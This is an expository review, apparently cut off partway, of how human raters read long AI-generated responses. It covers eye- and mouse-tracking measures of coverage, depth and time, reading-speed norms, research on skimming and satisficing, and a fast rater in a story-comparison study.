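# Skimming and reading depth when people evaluate long generated text

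## Rating long text and measuring how much of it was read

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and judge how good it is. The programs today are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the texts range from two-sentence answers to summaries, essays and short stories. The people who judge them are called raters. Many are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific and usually pay by the item. Others are expert raters, trained in the kind of judgement the task requires, such as teachers, professional writers or assessors.

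Raters usually either score a single text, say from 1 to 5 for coherence, or compare two texts. In a preference comparison, the rater sees a prompt (the request that a user typed) and two responses to it, and picks the better response.

Researchers use the verdicts to rank systems. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for instance, seven readers compared pairs of short stories and chose those by OpenAI's GPT-5 over those by the older GPT-4o in 60 to 63 percent of votes. Developers also train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two responses raters will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

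A rater's verdict is treated as a judgement of the whole text. That is usually a reasonable assumption for a fifty-word answer, but a crowdworker who is paid a fixed sum per item and has to compare two 900-word responses may skim. The verdict looks the same whether that person read all of the text or a third of it. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing How Annotators Think* that most datasets keep the verdict but not the process that led to it. A few recent datasets also record where raters looked.

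### What the eyes do on a page

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses of around 200 to 250 milliseconds, called fixations. Readers take in text during the fixations. Only the centre of the visual field, the fovea, resolves letters sharply, so a reader sees about seven or eight letters clearly in each fixation. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, repeats a rough calculation from these figures that explains why reading speed is limited. At four fixations a second and seven letters per fixation, a reader takes in 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word and its space take six characters.

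Some saccades, called regressions, move backwards to words the reader has already passed. In *The PSR corpus*, a paper on a collection of eye movements from people reading Persian sentences, regressions made up 14.6 percent of the valid data.

Readers also skip some words entirely. *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2* reports that readers usually skip about one word in three. The Persian readers in that study skipped 23 percent of words on their first pass, fixated 53 percent once and 25 percent more than once. They skipped mostly short, common and predictable words, as readers do in other languages. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* reports that skipping depends mainly on the word's length and the position from which the eyes jump.

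Readers may still take in a word they skip, meaning one they never fixate. *Eye Movements Reveal Effects of Visual Content on Eye Guidance* explains that readers skip a word more often when they can identify it in the parafovea, the zone of weaker vision around the fovea. *TURead*, a study of Turkish readers, found that people skipped short words more often than long ones both in silent reading and in reading aloud. Since people reading aloud have to pronounce the skipped words too, skipping a word does not mean they failed to read it.

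Someone who reads a page with full attention may not fixate on a quarter to a third of its words on the first pass. A rater whose eye-tracking record shows fixations on 65 percent of the words could therefore easily have read the text carefully.

### Coverage, depth and time

Three quantities describe how much of a text a rater read, and writers on the subject sometimes let one stand in for another.

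*Coverage* is the share of a text's words that the rater looked at for longer than a set minimum time. If *k* of a text's *n* words pass the minimum, coverage is *k/n*. The analyst sets the minimum to exclude words that the eyes only cross on the way to others. In one common model of reading, a first check that a word is familiar takes about 122 milliseconds, and that check plus grasping the meaning takes 151 to 233 milliseconds in total. *Reading Protocol* (Hienert, Kern and colleagues, 2019) accordingly treats words viewed for less than about 100 to 122 milliseconds as scanned and those above as read. De Langis and colleagues, who track a mouse pointer instead of the eyes, set the minimum at 160 milliseconds. Coverage figures from studies with different minimums cannot be compared directly.

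*Reading depth* is how far into the text the rater got, as a share of its length. If the text has *n* words and the last word that passes the minimum is at position *s*, then *s* is the stopping point and depth is *s/n*. No word after the stopping point counts towards coverage, so coverage cannot exceed depth. Depth can overstate how much was read, because a rater who reads the first hundred words and then glances at the closing line gets a depth of 100 percent.

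*Reading time* can mean gaze time, the total duration of fixations on the text's words, or clock time, which runs from when an item appears to when the rater submits a verdict. Clock time therefore also includes weighing the options, clicking, and any interruptions. Gaze time varies with the software used to calculate it. Hienert and colleagues ran the same recordings through their own software and a commercial package, and the average time on an abstract was 7.7 seconds with theirs and 9.2 with the commercial one, largely because their software ignored gaze on white space.

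Reading time, the share of words fixated and how far a rater gets can each give a different picture of how much of a 400-word response was read. Suppose that careful reading fixates two words in three and proceeds at 238 words a minute, the normal speed for English non-fiction. One rater reads the whole response carefully. Another reads parts of every paragraph and reaches the end in half the time. A third reads carefully but stops at word 200, which also takes half the time.

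| Rater | Words looked at | Coverage | Depth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 267 | 67% | 100% | 101 s |
| Dips in, reaches the end | 133 | 33% | 100% | 50 s |
| Reads carefully, stops halfway | 133 | 33% | 50% | 50 s |

A rater who reads scattered passages and a rater who stops halfway can have the same coverage and reading time, so only a record of which parts each one read can distinguish them. The rater who stopped read the first half in full and would probably notice a contradiction between the second and third sentences, but cannot notice a false claim in the final paragraph. The rater who read scattered passages might notice that claim, but only if they happened to read the sentence containing it.

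### Instruments

Researchers check other ways of measuring reading against the laboratory eye tracker. The participant first looks at a series of points on the screen to calibrate the tracker, and then a camera below the monitor follows their eyes. Software sorts the gaze points into fixations and saccades, usually by how fast the eye is moving. Hienert, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *EyeLiveMetrics*, set the boundary at 30 degrees of visual angle per second.

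Matching a fixation to a word is the harder part. The kind of eye tracker that Hienert and colleagues used in 2019 is accurate to between 0.4 and 1 degree. At a viewing distance of 65 centimetres, an error of one degree is about 11 millimetres, while a line of 12-point text is about 5 millimetres high. The tracker can therefore record a fixation on the wrong line, and poor calibration, head movement, glasses or contact lenses make this worse. An error of a line or two hardly matters when checking whether a rater reached the last paragraph, but it matters a great deal when checking whether they saw the word "not".

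Long texts scroll, and many trackers report positions on the monitor, so the analyst has to add the scrolling distance at each moment to find out which words were there. Pages that change while people read them, with menus that open or content that loads late, can also cause positions to be matched to the wrong words. EyeLiveMetrics therefore matches positions to words live in the browser. Participants also have to come to a laboratory, which keeps samples small. Two of the search experiments in the 2019 work had 32 and 25 participants.

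Mouse tracking can measure reading outside the laboratory. The page is blurred except around the mouse pointer, so readers have to move the pointer along the lines as they read, and the software records how long it stays on each word. De Langis and colleagues used this method with 300 crowdworkers who made preference comparisons. They cite earlier work in which mouse tracking picked up word skipping and regressions and detected standard reading effects about as sensitively as eye tracking. Until then, however, psychologists had used the method for passages of one or two sentences.

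The 160-millisecond minimum can make mouse data count short words as unread even when the rater read them. At 238 words a minute, a reader spends an average of 252 milliseconds on each word. Words in English non-fiction average 4.6 letters, so a pointer moving at an even pace would spend about 45 milliseconds on each character, counting the space. A three-letter word would get 135 milliseconds and fail the minimum, while a four-letter word would get 180 and pass. "The", "and" and "of" would therefore all be counted as unread. If the same rater moved the pointer evenly at twice the speed, only words of eight letters or more would pass, and coverage would fall sharply even though every line had come into view. Real readers do not move the pointer evenly, but the example shows that coverage measured this way depends on how fast the pointer moves as well as on which words the rater chooses to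 read.

De Langis and colleagues also apply the minimum to each visit before adding up the visits, so a word that the pointer crosses twice, for 100 milliseconds each time, counts as unseen.

The method also changes how people read. Raters averaged 315 to 338 milliseconds per word of the response, or about 180 to 190 words a minute, and seven of the 68 respondents in a pilot survey complained that the pointer slowed them down. Blurring removes most of what readers would see in their peripheral vision, and hides the headings and bold phrases that let them decide at a glance which paragraph to read. Raters who would normally jump around a long response may find it easier to read line by line. The bias could also run the other way, because slow reading gives impatient raters a reason to stop early.

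Nearly every crowdworker has a webcam, but webcams will not show which words a person read. De Langis and colleagues rejected them because their frame rates are too low and their calibration too unreliable to capture the small eye movements of reading. Hienert and colleagues (2024) likewise describe software that estimates gaze from webcam images as too inaccurate for uses that need precision. A webcam might still show whether someone faced the left or the right response.

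Scrolling is easier to record. A log of which part of the page was on the screen, and for how long, sets an upper limit on how much a rater read. A rater who never scrolled to the last third of a response cannot have read that third. Scrolling to the end doesn't show that the rater read the whole response, because people also scroll down to find the submit button. When a response fits on one screen, there is no scrolling to record.

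Time logs are the easiest measure to collect, and nearly every annotation platform can keep them. They give only a total time per item, so they don't show where in the text a rater spent that time. Logged times also tend to be too long when raters are unsupervised, and the work times that Mechanical Turk reports are notorious for this. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which 298 undergraduates read a textbook chapter, half of them in a laboratory and half at home. The laboratory group finished in 34 minutes, while the home group logged 69 minutes and scored no better on the quiz.

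No instrument on this list measures understanding. An eye tracker, for example, would register a sentence as looked at even if the reader's mind had wandered. In another experiment that Brysbaert reviews, participants read short passages sentence by sentence, and the experimenters sometimes asked them whether their minds had wandered during the sentence they had just read. They said yes for 36 percent of the probed sentences in easy texts and 42 percent in difficult ones.

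### How long reading takes

A time log is informative only when compared with a normal reading speed. For most of the last century, the commonly cited speed was 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traces this figure to short tests with easy material and to an influential table of ten skilled readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who averaged 308. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. People read fiction faster because its words are shorter. In a group of 48 regular readers who timed themselves through a whole book, the average was 260 words a minute, and most adults fall between 200 and 320.

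Word length accounts for much of the difference in reading speed between easy and hard texts. Brysbaert corrects for it by calculating the expected speed as 238 × 4.6 ÷ the average number of letters per word in the text. A technical response whose words average 5.4 letters has an expected speed of about 203 words a minute.

A rater comparing two 900-word responses to a 100-word prompt has 1,900 words to read, which takes about 8 minutes at 238 words a minute. A rater who submits a verdict after 3 minutes can have read at most 714 words at that speed, or 38 percent of the total. After the prompt, that leaves 614 words, enough for about two thirds of one response or a third of each. In general, the share of the text read cannot exceed reading speed × time ÷ length.

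At 300 words a minute, the top of the ordinary range, the full item takes 6.3 minutes to read, so a rater who spends 3 minutes can read at most 47 percent of it. At 175 words a minute it takes almost 11 minutes, and the share drops to 28 percent. The estimate of 238 words a minute is probably too high for many raters, because the studies behind it tested mostly university students. In one that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words a minute and the others 218. Older adults and people who read English as a second language are also slower. The 3 minutes also include any time raters spend deciding and going back to compare.

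If the logged time is far too short for the text, that is good evidence that an ordinary reader did not read everything. A long enough time is very weak evidence of full reading, since the reader may have spent some of it daydreaming or in another browser tab.

### The rater who took 108 seconds

Even the strong direction of the test can fail when the raters are unusual, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* contains an example. The researchers picked seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments out of 70 applicants. Each rater saw the same 60 pairs of stories, displayed side by side below the premise that had prompted them. For each pair, they chose which story was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, moving and complex, and which they preferred overall. They had seven days to finish and received a flat $100 each. The annotation software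 logged the time they spent on each pair.

The stories averaged about 530 words, so reading a pair of roughly 1,070 words would take 4.1 minutes at Brysbaert's fiction speed of 260 words a minute. The median time over all raters and pairs was 5.2 minutes, which leaves about a minute for the six choices. The typical time is therefore what one would expect from people who read both stories to the end.

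Annotator 6 is the exception, with a median of 108 seconds per pair and a mean of 131, while the slowest rater's median was 418 seconds. If Annotator 6 spent all of that time reading, the pace was about 590 words a minute at the median and 490 at the mean. (An earlier version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* described the stories as 450 words long, which would make the median pace 500.) But the logged time also includes making the six choices. If each choice took three seconds, 90 seconds of the median remain for reading, and the pace rises to more than 700 words a minute.

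Those speeds are far outside the normal range, though perhaps not all of them are impossible. Only 11 of Brysbaert's 48 book readers exceeded 300 words a minute. But a 1975 laboratory study found six university students who read a text of more than 4,000 words at over 450 words a minute and understood it as well as average readers did. A classic scheme of reading speeds puts skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650, and Annotator 6's median lies between the two. Brysbaert doubts that such fine distinctions exist and accepts only a difference between reading and scanning.

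The researchers kept Annotator 6's data because this rater was an English major and professional reader, used to getting through large amounts of text. The rater also kept a steady pace across the 60 pairs, with no sign of rushing at the end. Leaving this rater out changed the share of votes for the reasoning models by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the question, while leaving out some of the slower raters changed it by up to 4.1 points.

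Neither of the two checks can detect skimming. Someone who skims by habit does so from the start, so a check for rushing at the end would miss them. The leave-one-out check would miss them too, because removing one of seven raters shifts the average by only a sixth of the gap between that rater and the average. For overall preference, the average was 55.2 percent. A rater who read nothing and flipped a coin would average near 50 percent, and removing that rater would move the result by only about 0.9 points.

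The remaining explanation, Annotator 6's professional background, is a real reason to expect speed, but it doesn't establish whether Annotator 6 read quickly or skipped text. Annotator 6 may have read nearly every sentence at close to 600 words a minute, or may have read at 320, a brisk but ordinary speed for fiction, and covered 576 words, a little over half of each pair. Skilled readers of large volumes of fiction presumably get practice in both. The logged time would be 108 seconds either way. The flat fee, which worked out to about $46 an hour for Annotator 6 and about $19 for a rater at the overall median, doesn't help distinguish the two possibilities.

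Comparing Annotator 6's verdicts with those of the other raters, the usual check, is uninformative here because any two raters gave the same overall preference on only 51.9 percent of pairs, when chance would give 50 percent. Annotator 6 was not choosing at random, and in one set of 20 comparisons picked GPT-5's story over GPT-4o's 16 times. But GPT-5's sentences in that set averaged about 12 words and GPT-4o's about 19, a difference that a practised reader could notice in the opening paragraph.

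The researchers' case study is a pair of stories with the premise "Hide something from your reader until the very end," which ought to expose anyone who stopped early. In GPT-5's story, an unnamed narrator watches a woman pack up her childhood home, and the final sentence reveals that the narrator is the house. Five of the seven raters preferred the other story overall. Annotator 6 was among them and also sided with the majority on all five other questions. A rater who never reached the last sentence would have read a vague monologue and might well have voted the same way.

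## Skimming, and where readers stop

A rater who lacks the time or patience for a whole text can read fast, skim, search or give up partway, and only fast reading covers about as much of the text as normal reading. A fast reader follows every line at a higher speed than usual. A skimmer passes over parts of the text but usually still reaches the end. Someone searching for a word or fact scans the page without following the argument, and can stop on finding it. A reader who gives up reads normally to some point and nothing after it.

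People who set out to skim save time mostly by looking at fewer words. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) recorded the eye movements of 60 young adults at Lund University as they read 146-word texts with no time limit. Participants read each text under one of four instructions: read for understanding, read very thoroughly, skim while still trying to understand, or look for spelling errors. Strukelj and Niehorster estimated from a statistical model that skimming took about 43 percent less time than regular reading, while the average fixation was only about 3 percent shorter, so nearly all of the saving came from making fewer fixations. Skimmers skipped more words and went back to earlier words less often. They also answered about 0.7 fewer of the five comprehension questions correctly.

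### Skimming a text against reading half of it

Several early experiments suggested that skimmers do not manage to limit this loss to the unimportant parts of a text. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) reviews four experiments that Masson published in 1982, in which people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds. As they sped up, their memory for important and unimportant statements got worse by about the same amount. Later researchers found much the same with texts of 100 words and of about 500 words, the length of many chatbot responses.

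Duggan and Payne suspected that short texts give a skimmer too little to choose from. They also doubted the comparison, because equal drops in two test scores need not reflect equal losses of memory if the scores start at different levels. They therefore used texts of about 3,000 words and asked the more practical question of whether a reader with half the time they need does better to skim the whole text or read half of it properly.

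In their first experiment, 32 students at the University of Manchester read two articles adapted from *Scientific American*, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Each article had 11 pages, each with its own heading and a button that opened it. The students got a little over five minutes per article, so they would have had to read 600 words a minute to finish. Each student skimmed one article and could go anywhere in it. In the other, the student could open only the first half or only the second half, and read it from the start at normal speed.

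Afterwards the students marked 54 statements about the whole article as true or false. Some concerned points that other students had rated as important to the article, some concerned details with low ratings, and some were inferences that followed from the article without appearing in it. Duggan and Payne scored the answers with *d′* (d-prime), a measure of how well someone tells true statements from false ones:

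*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The hit rate is the share of true statements that the student marked true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements marked true. The function *z* turns each share into a position on the normal curve. A student who guesses scores 0, and one with a hit rate of 83 percent and a false-alarm rate of 28 percent scores about 1.5. Answering "true" to everything doesn't improve the score, because both rates rise together.

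Students scored 1.67 on important statements after skimming and 1.13 after reading half. The differences on details and inferences were small and not reliable. Skimming also made students more likely to answer "true". They accepted 40 percent of the false statements about details after skimming, against 32 percent after reading half. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they know the text better than they do. If so, a rater who skims a long response might find a false detail plausible, although the students in this experiment were studying the text rather than judging its quality.

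Skimming could help because readers are good at finding the important passages, or simply because they see some of every part of the article. A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. Another 32 students skimmed one article as before, but in the other they saw only the first half or only the second half of every paragraph, with the rest replaced by Xs. They could not choose what to read, but they read text from throughout the article. Scores were almost as high as with skimming, and none of the differences was reliable. Duggan and Payne had expected the first halves of paragraphs to be more useful than the second halves, but the data did not support this. They concluded that skimmers probably gain more from spreading their reading over the whole text than from identifying its most important parts. Scores were still slightly higher with skimming, and with only 16 students in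 each half-paragraph group, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage.

The last two experiments arranged the same pages like a website, with a home page, four topic pages and further pages below them. In Experiment 3A, students could move only up and down this hierarchy, so they had to go back up to get from one detailed page to the next, and skimming gave no advantage. Experiment 3B added links between the pages of a topic and on to the next topic, and skimming again gave an advantage for important statements.

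| Experiment | Compared with skimming | Important points: skimming / part-text | Details: skimming / part-text | Inferences: skimming / part-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 1.38 / 1.21 |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 1.36 / 1.32 |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 1.36 / 1.31 |
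| 3A | Half the topics, few links | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 1.06 / 1.19 |
| 3B | Half the topics, more links | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 | 1.09 / 0.96 |

The only reliable differences were on important points, in Experiments 1 and 3B. Skimming did not reliably improve memory for details or the ability to draw inferences in any experiment. Someone who skims a 3,000-word text can therefore expect to know its main points better than someone who reads half of it, but not to know more of its details.

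### The satisficing reader

Duggan and Payne explain skimming as satisficing, an idea that Payne and Will Reader had applied to reading two years earlier. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting the first option that is good enough, such as an offer on a house, without comparing all the options. A satisficing reader applies this rule repeatedly while reading a text.

The reader starts a passage, probably a paragraph, at its first sentence and keeps a rough sense of how quickly they are getting useful new information. When this rate falls below some threshold, they skip to the start of the next passage. The less time a reader has for the text, the higher the threshold should be.

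Suppose a reader leaves a paragraph after the first sentence that offers fewer than two new points. If the five sentences of a paragraph contain 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0 new points, the reader leaves after the third sentence with eight of the nine points. If they contain 1, 0, 0, 5 and 2, the reader leaves after the first sentence with one of the eight. The rule works when a paragraph that begins well is likely to be worth reading, as it is when writers put their main point first, but it misses anything important that comes after a dull opening.

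If skimmers start every paragraph but leave many unfinished, they should spend more time per word on the first half of a paragraph than on the second. Duggan and Payne recorded skimmers' eye movements in their second experiment, with usable data from 28 of the 32 students, and this was the clearest effect they found. The skimmers also moved from page to page as the account suggests. In the first experiment, they opened an average of nine of the 11 pages, and 31 of 32 students took the pages in order, apart from returns to earlier pages.

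Skimmers also spent more time on early pages and on paragraphs near the top of a page. Duggan and Payne had also expected this, but the simple rule doesn't predict it, because a reader with a fixed threshold should treat equally good paragraphs the same on page 2 and page 9. They suggest two explanations. Later paragraphs may yield less useful information, because writers put important things first and readers can guess part of the content from earlier paragraphs. Or readers may judge whole pages and documents as well as paragraphs, so that a dull paragraph lowers their expectations of everything after it.

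Running out of time could also explain the results for the early pages. The students who read half of the article in order, without skimming, also spent less time on their last pages than on their first. But running out of time does not explain why people who skimmed skipped the second halves of paragraphs throughout the text, so the paragraph data are better evidence for satisficing than the page data.

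A reader might also produce the paragraph pattern without monitoring anything, by habitually reading only the first few lines of each paragraph. In a follow-up, *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) reanalysed the same eye movements and found that skimmers had directed their attention to the most important information, which improved their scores on the memory test. A habit of reading first halves would not by itself have that effect, because the articles had equal numbers of important and unimportant test sentences in the first and second halves of paragraphs. But this evidence comes from the same recordings that suggested the monitoring account, so it needs confirming with new readers.

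In *The impact of hyperlinks, skim reading and perceived importance*, Jayes, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2022) conclude that skimmers are less able than people reading for comprehension to work out which sentences are important. They had one group rate the importance of each sentence in edited Wikipedia passages, then tracked the eyes of other people who either skimmed the passages or read them for comprehension. People spent longer on sentences with higher ratings, but the ratings made less difference to skimmers. This was true even though the raters had relied partly on clues that are easy to see, such as a sentence's length and position and whether it contained links.

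Text length may explain the difference, since their passages had 118 to 162 words and Duggan and Payne's articles had more than 3,000. A reader of a 150-word passage has little to skip to. Strukelj and Niehorster's texts were about as short, and their skimmers spread their time evenly down the page, while people who read normally looked more often at words near the beginning. Strukelj and Niehorster link the normal readers' pattern to rereading, perhaps because readers have to build up an understanding from nothing at the start of a text. So extra time on the beginning of a short text doesn't show that someone stopped early. There is good evidence of satisficing in long texts read under severe time pressure, but little in texts of 150 words.

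Nobody has directly measured how readers sense what they are gaining from a paragraph. In *Discretionary task interleaving* (2007), Payne, Duggan and Hansjörg Neth studied the decision to leave in a task where gains are easy to count. People made as many words as they could from two sets of letters and could switch between the sets whenever they liked. They switched often and spent more time on the more productive set. They went longer without finding a word before giving up on the less productive set, so they were not simply leaving after a fixed time without success. Most of their switches fit a rule from research on foraging animals, in which each success makes a patch look more promising and each moment without one makes it look less so. A similar rule may govern reading, though a sentence that adds little is harder to identify than a failure to find a word.

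### Dividing time among several texts

A rater who compares two responses has to divide time between them as well as within each one. In *Allocating time across multiple texts* (2007), Reader and Payne gave people either 7 or 15 minutes to study for an essay using four texts about the human heart. The texts ranged from easy to hard and were each around 1,500 words long, so there was too little time to read them all properly. Reader and Payne wanted to know whether people would *sample*, by looking briefly at all four texts and then picking the best, or *satisfice*, by starting on one and reading until it was no longer good enough.

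Satisficing was much more common. Readers who knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts, although they could judge difficulty only from the texts themselves. In a second experiment, Reader and Payne added an outline of each text. Sampling became the most common strategy, but people did not learn more.

Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, repeated the design with four or eight texts and either 15 minutes or at least 30 minutes of reading. They classed readers who opened all the texts in the first third of their time as samplers, and readers whose longest visit to each text was their first as satisficers. Of the 60 readers they analysed, 76.7 percent were satisficers and 6.7 percent were samplers. The remaining readers mostly satisficed with some of the texts.

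Someone who read the texts in menu order until time ran out, without judging any of them, would also count as a satisficer under this definition. How readers divided their time is stronger evidence that they were judging the texts. Wilkinson and colleagues varied the order of the texts between readers, so a person who ignored the content would on average have spent about as long on the hardest text as on the easiest.

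| Condition (four texts) | Share of time on easiest text | Share of time on hardest text |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 11% |
| 30 to 45 minutes | 26% | 17% |
| Studying for easy questions | 43% | 9% |
| Studying for difficult questions | 21% | 19% |

With less time, readers moved towards the easy text. The last two rows come from a separate experiment with 24 people, some of whom expected easy test questions and some difficult ones. Those who expected difficult questions spent half as large a share of their time on the easiest text as the others did. Six of them sampled, compared with three of the others, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

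These experiments resemble a preference comparison more than the single-article ones do, because people had several texts on one topic and had to decide how long to spend on each. They suggest that a rater in a hurry may spend more time on whichever response is easier to read, and so judge the harder one on less evidence. But the readers wanted to learn and could ignore a text they disliked, while a rater has to choose between two responses and so has some reason to look at both. Responses shown side by side are also easier to sample than texts behind a menu of page buttons. A rater can glance at the length, headings and opening lines of both before reading either, much as the readers with outlines could.

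### Reading for a purpose

What people read depends on what they are looking for. Strukelj and Niehorster found that people who read thoroughly took about 32 percent longer than regular readers and scored higher on the comprehension questions. People checking for spelling errors, of which the texts had none, took about 29 percent longer than regular readers, made longer fixations and skipped fewer words. But they scored 0.7 of a question lower than regular readers on comprehension, about as low as the skimmers.

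This result matters for raters because the spell-checkers missed much of the content, even though their reading time, coverage and depth would pass every test of effort in the previous section. A rater whose instructions stress grammar and fluency may read in a similar way and then judge unreliably whether the argument makes sense.

Readers who know a question in advance also look longer at the words that matter for answering it. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed people a question, then a passage, then four possible answers. The readers were Chinese students with good English, and a payment scheme rewarded speed. They averaged 457 words a minute and answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Another group had marked the words that mattered most for each answer, and the readers spent longer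 on these words, even after Zou and colleagues allowed for word length, word frequency and position on the page.

Where people looked depended on the kind of question. Answers to detail questions were spread throughout the passage, while the words useful for main-idea questions tended to be near the beginning. Readers with a main-idea question spent more time on the beginning than readers with a detail question. The question affected rereading more than the first pass, which suggests that the first pass was fairly general.

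The relevant words in these passages also tended to be long, and people look longer at long words whatever their reason for reading. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a version in which readers saw the passage before they knew the question. These readers slowed to 225 words a minute, and a word's relevance to the question no longer predicted how long they looked at it. Native English speakers who knew the question read at 506 words a minute, and relevance had a smaller effect on how long they looked at a word than it did for the Chinese readers, so fluent readers may depend less on focusing on relevant words.

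*Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* describes three other studies that also found that people reading to answer a question moved their eyes differently before, within and after the part of the text that contained the answer. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) also reviews work on skimming, speed reading, proofreading and linguistic annotation, and finds that the task consistently affects how people read.

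A rater usually knows the prompt and the rating question before reading. If the question is whether a response contains a factual error, the rater has a reason to read all of it, but if the question is which response is better overall, the rater may behave more like the readers with main-idea questions and concentrate on the opening. Zou and colleagues did not test this with raters, but it is a reasonable guess. If it is right, two raters given different questions may read different parts of the same text.

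### What people read on web pages

The best-known figure for how little people read online comes from Jakob Nielsen, a web usability consultant who in 2008 analysed 45,237 page views from a log of ordinary browsing. He estimated that on an average visit people had time to read at most 28 percent of the words on the page, and that 20 percent was more likely. Visits lasted only about 4.4 seconds longer for each additional 100 words, enough time to read about 18 of them at 250 words a minute.

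Nielsen calculated the 20 percent estimate from the length of each visit and an assumed reading speed, without tracking visitors' eyes, so it has the weaknesses of any time log. It is also an average, so a few visitors may have read everything while most read almost nothing, some because they had opened the wrong page. The figure is not an estimate of how much raters read, because raters have agreed to read the text and give a verdict, while website visitors can leave whenever they like.

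Nielsen also described the *F-shaped pattern* in 2006, based on eye-tracking of people on web pages. They read across the first lines, then read a shorter stretch a little further down, and then ran their eyes down the left-hand side. Their gaze traced roughly the letter F, and the words on the lower right went mostly unread. Nielsen's firm later explained that the pattern tends to appear when a page has long blocks of text with few headings or bullet points, and when visitors want to be quick and don't care enough to read every word. Other layouts produce other patterns.

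Duggan and Payne did not find an F-shaped reading pattern in their second experiment. Their skimmers started again at the beginning of each paragraph. These readers were preparing for a test, and all their pages were relevant. Duggan and Payne suggest that people on the web may first scan a page to see whether it has anything for them, and read properly only if it does. Their 2011 follow-up proposes that a mixture of satisficing and this kind of scanning could explain how people read online.

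Formatting gives a skimmer places to stop. Jayes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people read or skimmed Wikipedia pages. Readers normally spend longer on rare words than on common ones, which shows that they are identifying the words. Those who skimmed showed this difference only for words that were links. They had apparently used the links to find their way through the page and processed the rest less fully. People also pay more attention to words emphasised in bold and often remember them better. Chatbot responses often contain bold phrases and headings, and a rater who skims a response may take in little else. Jayes and colleagues also cite work in which asterisks led readers to judge less important information to be more important.

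### Readers who judge relevance

Search companies and researchers test search engines using people who judge whether documents are relevant to a query. These judges are closer to raters than ordinary web users are, because they must reach a decision about every text. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) found that judges first read until they formed a preliminary judgement, then read on with that judgement in mind. Document features unrelated to the query were better predictors of where they looked than features related to it, so the judges were not simply looking for the query's words.

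A reader who works in two stages may reach a verdict well before the end of the text, but can still change it while reading the rest. If readers seldom do, the second half of the text has little influence on their verdicts, even when they read it.

Bhattacharya, Rakshit and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Prediction from Eye-movements Using Semi-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the way people read a document can help predict their verdict on it. Their 24 students each saw a question, such as what Jesse Ventura's birth name was, and then judged whether a news article, averaging 178 words, helped to answer it. The researchers turned the path of each reader's eyes across the page into a picture and trained an image classifier on the pictures. The classifier predicted the reader's verdict with up to 80 percent accuracy, although it had no access to the question or the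 article.

In earlier studies that they review, reading speed and the share of words fixated were also good indicators of whether a reader would find a text relevant. A correlation between how much of a text people read and how they judge it does not show which caused the other. Someone who reads little of a text may judge it badly as a result, but someone who has already decided that it is irrelevant has less reason to read the rest. One of the studies found that eye movements in roughly the last two seconds of viewing distinguished relevant from irrelevant documents better than those near the beginning, which suggests that at least part of the decision comes late.

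The recordings of Bhattacharya and colleagues also show how an experiment can hide where readers stop. To move on from an article, the students had to look at the lower right corner of the screen for at least two seconds, so everyone's gaze ended at the bottom of the page, however much they had read. Taking the lowest fixation as the stopping point would therefore overestimate their reading depth. Scroll logs lead to the same error when the submit button is at the end of the page.

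López-Orozco, Guérin-Dugué and Lemaire studied the decision to stop in a task much closer to choosing between two responses. Their 22 participants read a paragraph and had to decide quickly whether it was more closely related to a given goal than another paragraph they had read before. Their model of when a reader has enough information to decide combines the number of fixations on the current paragraph with the difference between the two paragraphs in how similar their meaning is to the goal. It predicts that the reader will stop when this combination crosses a threshold. Such a reader stops when the comparison seems settled, which can happen while much of the information in the second paragraph is still unread. If raters read this way, how much of the second response they read would depend partly on the first.

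## What raters read when they compare model responses

Four research teams have recorded what raters look at while they compare responses to a prompt. Raters seem to have read all of the texts that were about 60 words long. On responses of 130 to 140 words, they skipped more and more towards the end, and on responses too long for the box that displayed them, they concentrated on the beginning. Length is probably one reason for these differences, but the teams also recruited different people and gave them different tasks.

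### The four datasets

De Langis and colleagues built their mouse-tracking dataset, PreferRead, from 1,000 items drawn at random from a public collection of chatbot conversations with preference labels. Each item has a prompt, which can include earlier turns of the conversation, and two responses. The prompts averaged 84 words, the chosen responses 142 and the rejected responses 130. The 300 crowdworkers saw the two responses side by side, in random order, and were told to read both carefully. Each worker judged ten items for $3, and three people judged each item. At the pace they read, ten items take roughly 18 minutes, so they earned at most about $10 an hour.

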